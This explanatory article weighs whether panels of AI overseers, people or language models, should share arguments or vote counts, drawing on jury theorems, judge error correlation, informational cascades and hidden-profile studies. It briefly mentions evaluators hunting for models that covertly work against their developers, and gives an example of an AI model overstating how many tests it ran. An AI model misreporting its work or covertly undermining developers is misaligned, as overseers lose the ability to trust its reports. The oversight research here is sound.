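# Sharing arguments versus sharing vote counts among multiple AI overseers

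## Panels of overseers and what can pass between them

Developers, benchmark makers and auditors often give the same piece of artificial intelligence (AI) work to a panel of overseers, or judges, who may be people or AI models. Each judge gives a verdict, such as "correct" or "unsafe", and someone combines the verdicts into one. Some panels vote more than once, and between votes the members learn how many judges said yes, what reasons the others gave, or both. This can change how they vote the next time. Psychologists have studied such influence in human groups since Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the early 1950s, and computer scientists now run similar experiments on panels of language models, the AI systems that read and write text.

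In a simple example, seven judges must decide whether a piece of AI-written code correctly calculates the average price of the items in an online order. Each judge reads the code alone; five say it is correct and two say it isn't. One dissenter writes that the code divides by the number of items, so it will crash when an order is empty. The other complains more vaguely that the code looks too short for the job. All seven can then judge again, but whoever runs the panel must first choose what to show them.

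### Why AI work goes to several judges

The usual reason for using a panel is statistical. The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) shows that if voters are each right more often than not and make independent mistakes, the majority is more likely to be right as more of them vote. Seven such judges, each right 70 percent of the time, produce a correct majority about 87 percent of the time. But language models often make the same mistakes, which violates the independence condition. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put nine models from seven families on one panel and found that their votes held roughly as much information as two independent ones. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member.

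Panels are still common. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in theoretical computer science, uses three separately sampled runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check each AI-written proof. The runs exchange no information, and the benchmark accepts a proof if at least two of them pass it.

Human panels do similar work. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. Thirty expert reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9, 2026, to grade anonymized AI proofs for the project's third batch (First Proof, 2026). *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees read each proof in the second batch. They could ask one another mathematical questions only to clarify, and were told to make their own judgments.

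Several overseers do not always make a panel in this sense. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names four outside organizations whose staff will examine the company's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the separate assignment each one has. Apollo, for instance, looks for models that covertly work against their developers, while METR searches one large training run for misbehavior. Their findings may complement each other, but nobody can count them as votes on one question. If all four judged the same safety claim, someone would have to decide what to pass between them.

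### One round of revision

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a general procedure in which a judge gives an opinion, receives some information, and may then revise the opinion. The judge can be a person, a group of people or a chatbot. The procedure covers Asch's experiments, a person consulting an adviser, and Delphi, a method in which anonymous experts answer the same questions over several rounds. For the seven code reviewers, one round runs as follows.

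In the blind round, each judge reads the code and records a verdict, usually with reasons, before seeing anything from the others. These verdicts are not necessarily statistically independent, because seven copies of one model can all overlook the same bug.

After human judges answer, a facilitator collects their answers and sends a message back; for models, a program pastes text into the next prompt. Each judge normally sees the views of the other six, so the message depends on who receives it. If five judges say yes and two say no, a judge who said yes learns that four others agree and two disagree, while a judge who said no learns that one other agrees and five disagree. Bolger and colleagues controlled this balance in their experiment by showing people answers collected earlier from other participants. In their smallest simulated groups, which also had seven members, each participant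 saw six answers, always split four to two against the participant's own.

Then the judges revise. Each has the first verdict at hand, and confirms or changes it.

Last, someone combines the verdicts. For the code, a simple majority needs four of seven. First Proof's editors instead read the referees' reports on each second-batch proof and issued a single verdict. In the third batch, a proof passed if its mean correctness score was at least 0.5, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. Some procedures repeat the cycle. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which model judges continue until they all agree or reach a maximum number of rounds, after which the majority decides. A single round is easier to study because every judge receives exactly one message.

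### What the message can contain

| Message | What one of the two dissenters would receive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A request to judge the code again |
| The count | Five of the other six said yes, one said no |
| The arguments | Reasons for and against, without a tally |
| Both | The tally and the reasons |
| Extras | How confident each judge is, or who each judge is |

Arguments are harder to separate from the vote count than the table suggests. An argument nearly always reveals its writer's verdict, so a judge who reads all six can count the votes. To send arguments without a count, an organizer has to send one case for each side or merge the duplicates. Most experiments do neither. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, for instance, showed models either their peers' answers alone or the answers with the reasoning. This comparison measures the effect of adding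 reasons to a count, but not the effect of reasons without one.

The number of answers on one side can also differ from the number of distinct reasons given for them. Bolger and colleagues showed some participants answers in which everyone on the same side gave a version of the same rationale, and showed others three different rationales per side. In the largest groups, a participant in the first condition could face twelve opposing answers but only one opposing reason.

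Delphi organizers sometimes report the panelists' confidence but keep their names hidden. Bolger and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that groups can otherwise follow their most dogmatic or dominant members instead of the best informed. On a panel of models, the label of a well-known system might have the same effect as a name.

### Four answers

Hu and colleagues argue that model judges should share their arguments, because a majority vote fails whenever the correct verdict is in the minority. They prove that debate beats the initial vote if at least one first response reflects the right understanding of the task and, among other conditions, the judges' responses are independent once that understanding is fixed. They grant that the independence condition may fail when judges copy one another or share strong biases, which is a serious limitation for panels of similar models. *Beyond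 Answer Sharing* (2026) also favors sharing arguments, but proposes that each judge address the reasoning of one particular peer, because in a shared pool the number of conflicting answers may outweigh a correct derivation.

Support for sharing only vote counts comes largely from practice. Some Delphi organizers return only the group's mean or median, and in most prediction markets, where people bet on future events, traders see little besides prices. Bolger and colleagues doubt that comments would help such a market, since competing traders are as likely to post disinformation as information. Sharing counts also takes less computation. In tests by Hao and colleagues, a panel that exchanged only answers used about 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, against about 7,000 when reasoning was included.

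One option is to pass nothing between overseers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) supports this for panels made of copies of one model, arguing that the copies do better when each corrects its own work in isolation than when they debate without guidance. First Proof's rule for its second-batch referees, who are human, is close to this.

*Overseers can pass both, in a set order.* The prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells a model to rederive the key steps before it reads its peers, and then to consider only objections that identify a specific wrong number, formula or factual claim. Of the two complaints about the code, only the one about empty orders would qualify.

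That prompt doesn't enforce the order it specifies, because it already contains the peers' responses. An experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) suggests why this could matter. It forced models to answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning, and many of the eventual changes of answer had already appeared. An organizer who wants independent work to come first would do better to withhold the peers' messages until that work is finished.

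### Measuring what a round does

Suppose the dissenters are right and the code crashes on empty orders. Then two of the seven judges are correct, so individual accuracy is 29 percent, and the majority is wrong. If the argument about empty orders persuades one of the other five, individual accuracy rises to 43 percent, but the panel still approves faulty code. If it persuades a second, the majority becomes correct. Individual and majority accuracy therefore need to be reported separately, since the first can improve without the second.

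A flip is a change of verdict between one round and the next. With only two possible verdicts, every flip either corrects an error or introduces one. On multiple-choice questions, a judge can also move from one wrong answer to another, and such moves made up about a third of the flips that Hao and colleagues attributed to the influence of peers' answers. A total count of flips doesn't distinguish these cases, so it has to be reported with a breakdown by direction.

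Bolger and colleagues score a change from wrong to right as +1, a change from right to wrong as −1 and no change as 0, then add up the scores over many questions. They use many questions because a judge who starts with the right answer can only keep it or get worse. For the same reason, a count of harmful flips means little without the number of judges who started out right. In the example, only two judges could make a harmful flip, and five could make a helpful one.

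Now suppose that the two dissenters switch to the verdict of the other five. Majority accuracy does not change, since the panel was already wrong and still is. But the five-to-two split, which might have led someone to run the code on an empty order, is gone. The panel has moved from a divided error to a unanimous error, a wrong verdict on which every member agrees. Unanimity, the share of items on which all the judges agree, does not distinguish this from convergence on the correct verdict, because it rises equally in both cases.

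Panels that only vote also make unanimous errors. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three model judges declared a factual claim supported or refuted although the evidence conflicted. In 14 of them, all three judges agreed on the wrong verdict. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted by the other two. A rule that let the panel reach a verdict only when no judge reported a conflict caught 89 percent of the conflicting cases, against 77 percent under majority vote, but it cut accuracy on claims with a clear answer from 78 to 67 percent. Dissent therefore helps detect conflicting evidence but also raises false alarms, and no rule based on dissent can catch the 14 unanimous cases. Catching those requires evidence from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to identify a panel's risky approvals and have them checked against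 sources. Because some unanimous errors exist before any exchange, a study of exchange has to count them in the blind round as well as after the revision.

### The second look

One of the dissenters sees that five colleagues said yes and changes to yes. The count may have caused the change, but judges also change their verdicts when nobody shows them anything. A person who rereads the code may notice a line they had missed that handles empty orders. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and a request to reconsider may act as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Hao and colleagues found that, on questions that had divided its panel, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers when it was only asked to reconsider.

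To account for judges who would change their answers anyway, a study can have some judges reconsider without receiving anything from the others and count only the flips beyond that baseline as evidence of influence. Hao and colleagues ran this control alongside two kinds of message. Starting from the same first answer, each model answered again in three separate calls, once with no peer information, once with the peers' answers, and once with the peers' answers and reasoning. They attributed a flip to the peers' answers only if the model had kept its first answer when given no peer information and then moved to an answer that some peer had given. They attributed a flip to the reasoning only if the model had kept its first answer in both of the other conditions.

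This design is easy to run with models, because an experimenter can start the same model three times from the same point. A person cannot unread the vote count, so studies of people need separate groups, randomly assigned to different messages. Even with models, the cause of any single flip remains uncertain, because an answer that stayed the same on one second look might have changed on another. Comparing flip rates across many items is more reliable.

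The control also has to use the same request as the condition with a message. *The Cost of Consensus* keeps the structure of the revision prompt but leaves out the peers' responses. It adds a condition in which models receive their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text in the prompt shifts answers regardless of its content. *Group Perspective Matters* also has a prompt for models without peers, but it has the model check only its least certain step, while the version with peers has the model derive all the key steps again. Comparing those two would mix the effect of the peers with the effect of the wording.

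Bolger and colleagues' experiment can compare larger groups with smaller ones, but none of its ten conditions was a second-look group. Every participant read other people's answers before revising, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their forecasts with nothing to read.

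## What a vote count tells another judge

Suppose one of the seven judges thinks the code is faulty, then learns that four of the other six called it correct and two called it faulty. Whether the judge should switch depends on how often these judges are right and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Votes that are independent

Suppose that correct and faulty programs are equally common, and that each judge is right about either kind with probability p = 0.7, independently of the others. A judge then votes "correct" on 70 percent of correct programs and 30 percent of faulty ones, so a "correct" vote is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely when the code is correct as when it is faulty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a "correct" vote multiplies the odds that the code is correct by about 2.3, and an "incorrect" vote divides them by the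 same number. Equivalently, each "correct" vote adds ln(p/(1 − p)), about 0.85 at p = 0.7, to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds), and each "incorrect" vote subtracts the same amount.

The judge's own verdict counts as one vote for "incorrect", which makes the tally four to three for "correct". Three votes on each side cancel, and the remaining vote gives odds of 7 to 3 that the code is correct. The judge, who was initially 70 percent sure that the code was faulty, should now be 70 percent sure that it is correct.

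Under these assumptions, only the margin matters. A vote of forty to thirty-nine leaves one net vote, so it also justifies 70 percent. A message that gives only the share of "correct" votes is therefore incomplete, because 60 percent could mean a margin of two among ten judges or twenty among a hundred.

The same tally should not change every judge's verdict. A judge who has traced the code line by line and is 90 percent sure of a fault starts at odds of 1 to 9 for "correct". A net two votes for "correct" from the other six judges multiply those odds by about 5.4, raising the probability of "correct" to 38 percent, so this judge should become less sure of the fault but keep the verdict.

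Judges also differ in accuracy, but a plain tally counts their votes equally. The vote of a judge who is right 90 percent of the time should have a weight of 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of two judges who are right 70 percent of the time (1.7) but less than that of three (2.5). The vote of a judge who is right half the time should have no weight.

The direction of a vote can matter as well. Suppose all seven reviewers are lenient and approve 95 percent of correct programs but also 55 percent of faulty ones. Their overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but an approval is now weak evidence because faulty code gets one more than half the time. An objection is stronger evidence because it is nine times as likely for faulty code as for correct code, so one objection slightly outweighs four approvals. A tally of five to two for "correct" would make the code 93 percent likely to be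 correct if the reviewers' errors were symmetric, but only 16 percent likely if the reviewers were this lenient. Someone who sees the tally but not the reviewers' past error rates can't know which figure applies.

### Judges that share mistakes

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to meet. If six colleagues all overlooked the same line, their six approvals are close to one approval repeated. The effective number of votes measures this loss. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Averaging the errors of n independent judges would cut the variance of a single judge's error to 1/n of its size. With correlation r, averaging only cuts it to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is what a smaller number of independent judges would achieve, namely

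n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine judges with r = 0.4 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes (9/4.2). Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.5 here.

At r = 0.4, the seven votes in the four-to-three tally carry as much information as about 2.1 independent votes, roughly three tenths of their number. As a rough correction, the judge can scale the one-vote margin down to three tenths of a vote, and should then be about 56 percent sure that the code is correct instead of 70 percent.

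A correlation near 0.4 is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used 1,000 items from each of three datasets of language-inference questions. In two datasets, a judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

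| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes, out of nine | Majority vote right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The last column is a demanding comparison because nobody knows which judge is best until the correct answers are known. Comparing the panel with independent judges better measures what it lost. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent of the MNLI items, but the panel was right on 72 percent. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of those items, and 29 of these unanimous verdicts, about 9 percent, were wrong. Independent votes would have produced almost no unanimous errors.

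Using models from different developers did little to fix this. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the models came from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike, and the nine votes were equivalent to 1.94 independent votes. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel whose members err independently.

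Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the "right" label for an ambiguous sentence pair is only the one most annotators preferred. But the nine votes were worth only 2.67 even on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. They were worth 2.0 in another test, where the models chose the better of two AI responses. That test had a firmer answer key and is closer to what overseers do. Ten human annotators were worth about four to six votes on the inference questions, although the comparison favors them because their own majority supplied the answers. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

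Judges can agree closely even when their accuracy is close to chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had AI judges predict the winners of 330 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which version gets more of them to buy or sign up. The correct answer therefore depends on visitors' behavior, not an annotator's taste. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Judges that differed in model or prompt had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88 with one another, but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes. Sixteen of their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Fifteen human experts had a kappa of 0.53 with one another and about zero with the outcomes, and their combined votes were equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

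Vote margins were of some use in this data. On tests with statistically significant results, kappa rose from 0.11 to 0.31 when Dooskin kept only the predictions with a wide margin. But Dooskin tried four margins, and in a later check on new tests, 33 unanimous predictions did no better than chance, though that check was too small to settle the matter. Dooskin's employer, Squoosh, sells predictions of this kind, which makes the unfavorable results more persuasive than the favorable one.

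A judge therefore can't estimate p or r from how well the others agree. It has to estimate both from earlier items whose right answers are now known.

### Judges who vote in turn

Judges who see one another's verdicts before giving their own can lose independence in a second way, even if they all reason perfectly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing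 from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people go to A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the phenomenon. In an informational cascade, a person who has seen what others did does best to follow them, regardless of his or her own information. The paper's basic model closely fits the code reviewers. Suppose the code is faulty and the seven judges vote in turn, each seeing only the earlier verdicts. Each judge's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, but the first two judges happen to get evidence that the code is sound.

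| Judge | Own evidence points to | Earlier verdicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | None | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | 1 correct | Correct |
| 3 | Incorrect | 2 correct | Correct |
| 4 | Incorrect | 3 correct | Correct |
| 5 to 7 | Incorrect | 4 to 6 correct | Correct |

Judge 3 sees two votes for "correct" and has one piece of evidence against it. The evidence cancels one vote, and the remaining vote makes "correct" 70 percent likely, so judge 3 approves the code. Judge 4 can work out that judge 3 would have approved it with either kind of evidence, and so ignores that vote. This puts judge 4 and every later judge in the same position as judge 3. The panel approves faulty code by seven votes to none, although five of its members had evidence against it.

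A cascade can settle on the right verdict, but it wastes most of the judges' information. If p = 0.7 and judges toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of judges has about a 25 percent chance of settling on the wrong verdict, according to the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues. One judge working alone is wrong 30 percent of the time, and a majority of seven judges voting blind is wrong only 13 percent of the time. A wrong cascade rests on very few early votes, so a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it, provided people realize how little evidence the long run of agreement provides.

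Simultaneous blind votes avoid the problem because each verdict depends only on the judge's own evidence. In the example, the seven judges would have split five to two for "incorrect", and anyone who saw that tally could put the chance of a fault at 93 percent. Banerjee describes a similar remedy. People may all agree, before they know their places in line, to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

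Blind voting keeps only the first round of votes independent. If all seven judges then read the five-to-two tally and apply the log-odds rule, all seven will vote "incorrect" in the second round. Someone who treated these as seven new independent votes would compute a 99.7 percent chance of a fault, but the evidence still supports only 93 percent, so the blind tally is the one to keep.

### People who saw only numbers

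Real judges seldom know p or r, and several experiments have tested how people respond to numbers given without arguments. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. In silent groups of twelve, the students gave five estimates per question. Between estimates they saw the group's average, all twelve estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform for its own sake.

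When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not clearly improve. As the estimates converged, the true answer ended up closer to the edge of their range, or outside it. An outsider who consulted such a group would see close agreement on an answer that was not clearly more accurate than before.

The individuals may still have become more accurate. For numerical estimates, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their estimates. If the true value is 100 and two people estimate 80 and 140, their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The variance is 900, so the members' average squared error is 1,000. If both people move to 110, the group's error stays at 100, but the members' error falls from 1,000 to 100. An outsider then no longer sees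 the spread, which would have shown that at least one of them was far off.

*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) disputed the Zurich result, but its groups exchanged more than numbers. Each group of eight to ten people saw a table of one another's first estimates and confidence ratings, then had 90 seconds to discuss the question and their reasons in an online chat. Their second estimates were significantly better on 12 of 16 questions, while people who worked alone improved on none. This is good evidence that sharing numbers and discussing the question together improve accuracy, but it can't separate their effects.

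Gürçay and colleagues' reanalysis of the Zurich data is more relevant here, because those students saw only numbers. They measured each estimate's plain distance from the truth, where the original study had used logarithms, and applied more sensitive tests. They found that seeing the others' numbers did help. This finding and the main claim of Lorenz and colleagues can both be right, because the tests compare individuals' errors and the claim concerns the group's error.

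*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment, which Becker ran with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Some revised their estimates alone. The others belonged to networks of 40 and saw only the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43 percent over two revisions, while the error of the group's median fell by 12 percent and that of its mean by 10 percent. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such a gain in accuracy.

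The mean improved because the more accurate people changed their estimates less, even after allowing for how far they had started from their neighbors' average. Their estimates therefore had more influence on the final result. This pattern did not hold when one person had far more connections than the rest. The group then moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models such a crowd mathematically. It concludes that whether influence helps depends on how accurate and diverse the group is at the start, so it makes little sense to ask whether influence helps in general.

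Errors are less likely to cancel out in verdicts than in estimates, because two wrong estimates can average out to the truth but there is no midpoint between "correct" and "incorrect". *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016) reports an experiment at the University of Auckland that is closer to a panel that votes. Fifty-two students answered five questions ten times each. Every question had one right answer, one wrong answer and the option "I am not sure". Before answering again, the students saw how many of the people linked to them had chosen each option. They earned ten tokens for a right answer, six for "I am not sure" and none for a wrong answer.

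| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines making widgets (logic) | 41% | 35% | 24% | 60% |
| Which cards test a rule (logic) | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |
| Name of a film character (fact) | 37% | 8% | 55% | 78% |
| Great Wall visible from the Moon (fact) | 41% | 27% | 32% | 59% |
| More black or white dots (fact) | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |

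The vote counts influenced students as much on the two logic puzzles as on the factual questions, which is surprising because anyone can solve a logic puzzle without help. But the students had only 30 seconds for each revision, so copying was much easier than solving the puzzle again.

Accuracy depended on what Girard and colleagues call trickiness, the share of people who confidently give the wrong answer at first. The card puzzle and the dots question started out equally hard, with only a quarter of the students right on each. On the dots question, most of the others admitted that they were unsure, and the group learned. On the card puzzle, nearly half were confidently wrong, and ten rounds of feedback barely helped. Trickiness may not explain the whole difference, because the students knew that someone in the room had received the answer to the dots question and so had a good reason to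 follow the first definite votes. The experiment also had no second-look group, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking time.

The log-odds rule explains why tricky questions are dangerous. When p is below one half, ln(p/(1 − p)) is negative, so every vote is evidence against the verdict it supports. This was the case for the card puzzle, where only about 35 percent of the students who gave a definite answer were right. A judge who is right 70 percent of the time overall can still fall below one half on a particular kind of question, and the tally doesn't show when that happens.

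### When a count is enough

If judges err independently and are equally well informed, the vote count is a sufficient statistic, meaning that knowing who voted which way would reveal nothing more about the right verdict. Reading the judges' reasons would also add nothing if each judge could report only which verdict they lean toward, and all leaned equally strongly.

Counts are also easy to share, because nobody has to summarize them or remove clues to who wrote them. An organizer who has old verdicts and known answers can estimate p and r and print them next to the tally. Readers then know, for example, that the other six judges are each right 70 percent of the time and together are worth two votes.

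A vote is also hard to embellish. An eloquent judge who is wrong gets only one vote, and so does a model that has learned to sound convincing. Numerical averages lack this protection because one extreme estimate can shift them. Lorenz and colleagues report that a few of the Zurich students entered absurdly large estimates to see how far they could push the average. Those estimates would barely move a median, and in a count of verdicts each student would have only one vote.

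A judge who has found something decisive still gets only one vote. A reviewer who noticed that the code crashes on an empty order counts the same in the tally as one who thought the code looked too short.

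## What an argument adds to a vote

The reviewer who noticed that the code crashes on an empty order could report 99 percent confidence that it is incorrect, which conveys more than a bare "incorrect" without requiring an argument. Judges who exchanged exact probabilities and kept revising them might not need to share their reasons. Two theorems show how much such an exchange can achieve.

### Agreement without the facts

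*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same beliefs and then learn different things. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they must be equal, even when they are based on very different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), two people take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. The paper shows that they eventually agree if each could have learned only a finite number of different things, although they may first repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds. But the probability they agree on is not always the one they would have reached by telling each other what they knew.

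Two people each flip a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50 percent whether they see heads or tails, so neither can learn anything about the other's coin from the estimate, however many times they exchange estimates. They agree and know that they agree. Yet as soon as one of them says "mine is heads", the other knows for certain whether the coins match. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, give an example with the same structure, in which two firms each know only whether they themselves made a profit and must estimate the chance that both had the same result.

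Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, and a small change to the coins shows why. If both coins land heads 51 percent of the time, a person who sees heads says 51 percent and a person who sees tails says 49 percent, so each figure reveals how that person's coin landed. In their model, one exchange of probabilities almost always works as well as pooling the facts.

That result applies less well to real overseers, because it requires each person to report an exact probability and the listener to know which observation would have produced it. If the two people with the slightly biased coins rounded to the nearest ten percent, both would say 50 again. An overseer also has no list of everything a colleague might have seen. A LessWrong post on *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that a person who tries to reason this way will often not know what a new figure implies.

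Overseers face the two-coin problem whenever they have to check whether two records agree. Suppose an AI model reports that it ran 40 tests on its code and that all of them passed. One judge reads this report, and another reads the computer's log, which lists 32 tests, all passed. Both must decide whether the model described its testing accurately. Neither sees anything wrong, so each votes "accurate" with 90 percent confidence, based only on how often the model's reports are accurate. Sharing their votes and confidence levels gives neither judge a reason to reconsider. If one judge mentions the 40 tests and the other the 32, both can see that eight are missing from the log. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a second log, but the judges now know to look for the missing tests.

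An argument helps here only if it includes the number. A judge who writes "all the tests in the log passed" gives an honest reason for the vote but leaves out the number, which is the one fact the other judge needed.

Confidence figures work much better when each judge's evidence bears on the answer by itself. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 21 students in groups of three. Each student in a group watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks, all produced by the same coin, and guessed whether the coin was fair or came up red 60 percent of the time. The students reported how confident they were, then discussed the matter and gave a joint answer. A formula that weighted each vote by the log-odds of the student's confidence was as accurate as the real groups, while a plain majority vote was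 less accurate. Seven groups are a small sample, but the result is what theory predicts. Each sequence was a separate clue about the coin, and a probability can summarize such a clue, but not a fact that is informative only when combined with what another judge knows.

### What an argument can supply

| What the argument supplies | Example from the code reviewers | What another judge gains |
|---|---|---|
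| New evidence | "I ran the code on an empty order and it crashed." | A fact that the judge did not have |
| A sign of shared evidence | "I approved it because the supplied tests pass." | A warning that several votes may rest on one test result |
| A claim to check | "Line 12 divides by the number of items, which can be zero." | A place to look |
| A reason to discount the vote | "The code looks too short for the job." | Knowledge that the vote rests on very little |

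A claim that a judge can check is valuable because the judge doesn't have to trust whoever made it. The judge only needs to read line 12 to check the claim about it, whereas using a vote properly requires knowing how often the voter is right. If the claim is true, it outweighs any number of approvals. The judge does have to check it, though, because wrong arguments can persuade people too.

A tally weights every vote equally, but overseers who read the reasons behind a vote can discount it if those reasons are weak, even when the judge's stated confidence is misleading. For example, if a reviewer is 90 percent sure that the code is faulty because it looks too short, a colleague who reads that reason can give the vote almost no weight.

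Arguments can show when overseers are relying on the same evidence, which helps avoid the double counting that can occur in a tally of votes. The LessWrong post describes a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails and that lands on its favored side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90 percent sure that the coin favors heads. Their combined evidence supports 90 percent if they saw the same flip and 99 percent if they saw different ones. If they share only their probabilities, they have to allow for both possibilities and settle on 94 percent, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. They could correct this by saying which flip they saw.

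The same repair can change a panel's verdict. When the seven code reviewers' votes were treated as independent, their five-to-two tally made the code 93 percent likely to be correct. Suppose their arguments show that four of the five who approved it did so because the same set of tests passed, while the other three reviewers each traced the code in a different way. The four approvals should then count as one, which leaves two votes on each side and lowers the chance that the code is correct to 50 percent. An error correlation estimated from past items would measure only how much these reviewers overlap on average.

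However, arguments reveal shared sources more easily than shared blind spots. If six judges all overlook line 12, none will mention it, and they may give six different reasons for approving the code.

Readers also struggle to discount repetition, even when they notice it. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), people listened to recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good qualities and two bad ones, while B had three of each. Listeners who heard every quality once rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at 46. A second group heard a recording that repeated B's good qualities and D's bad ones in slightly different words, and rated B at 56 and D at 55. A third group heard the same recording after being warned to ignore repetitions, and still rated B at 60 and D at 55. Merging duplicate arguments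 before anyone reads them therefore looks safer than asking readers to discount the repeats.

### Hidden profiles

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the founding study of groups with scattered information in 1985. Researchers now call a decision a hidden profile when each member's own information favors a worse option and the group can find the best one only by pooling what each member alone knows. Fiedler and colleagues give a simple example with three judges and two job candidates, A and B. All three judges know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's six strengths and two of B's six weaknesses that the other judges don't know.

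| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| What each judge knows | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| What the three know together | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges vote for B, although A is clearly better. This is another case of double counting, because each of A's three weaknesses influences all three votes, while each of its six strengths influences only one.

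Asking the judges to justify their votes may not help. All three already know every fact in favor of B, and every private fact counts against B. If each judge listed only the reasons for their choice, they would tell one another nothing new. They also have to report the facts that don't fit their verdict.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* that decision quality in the meta-analysis correlated at 0.56 with how much of the members' private information came out, and at 0.25 with how far the discussion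 concentrated on it. Mentioning each private fact therefore seems to matter more than spending a long time on it. But these are correlations, and groups that share more may also decide better for other reasons.

In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. But groups spent most of their time discussing what everyone already knew, and those that talked more tended to share less of their private information, according to The Psychologist magazine's account of the analysis.

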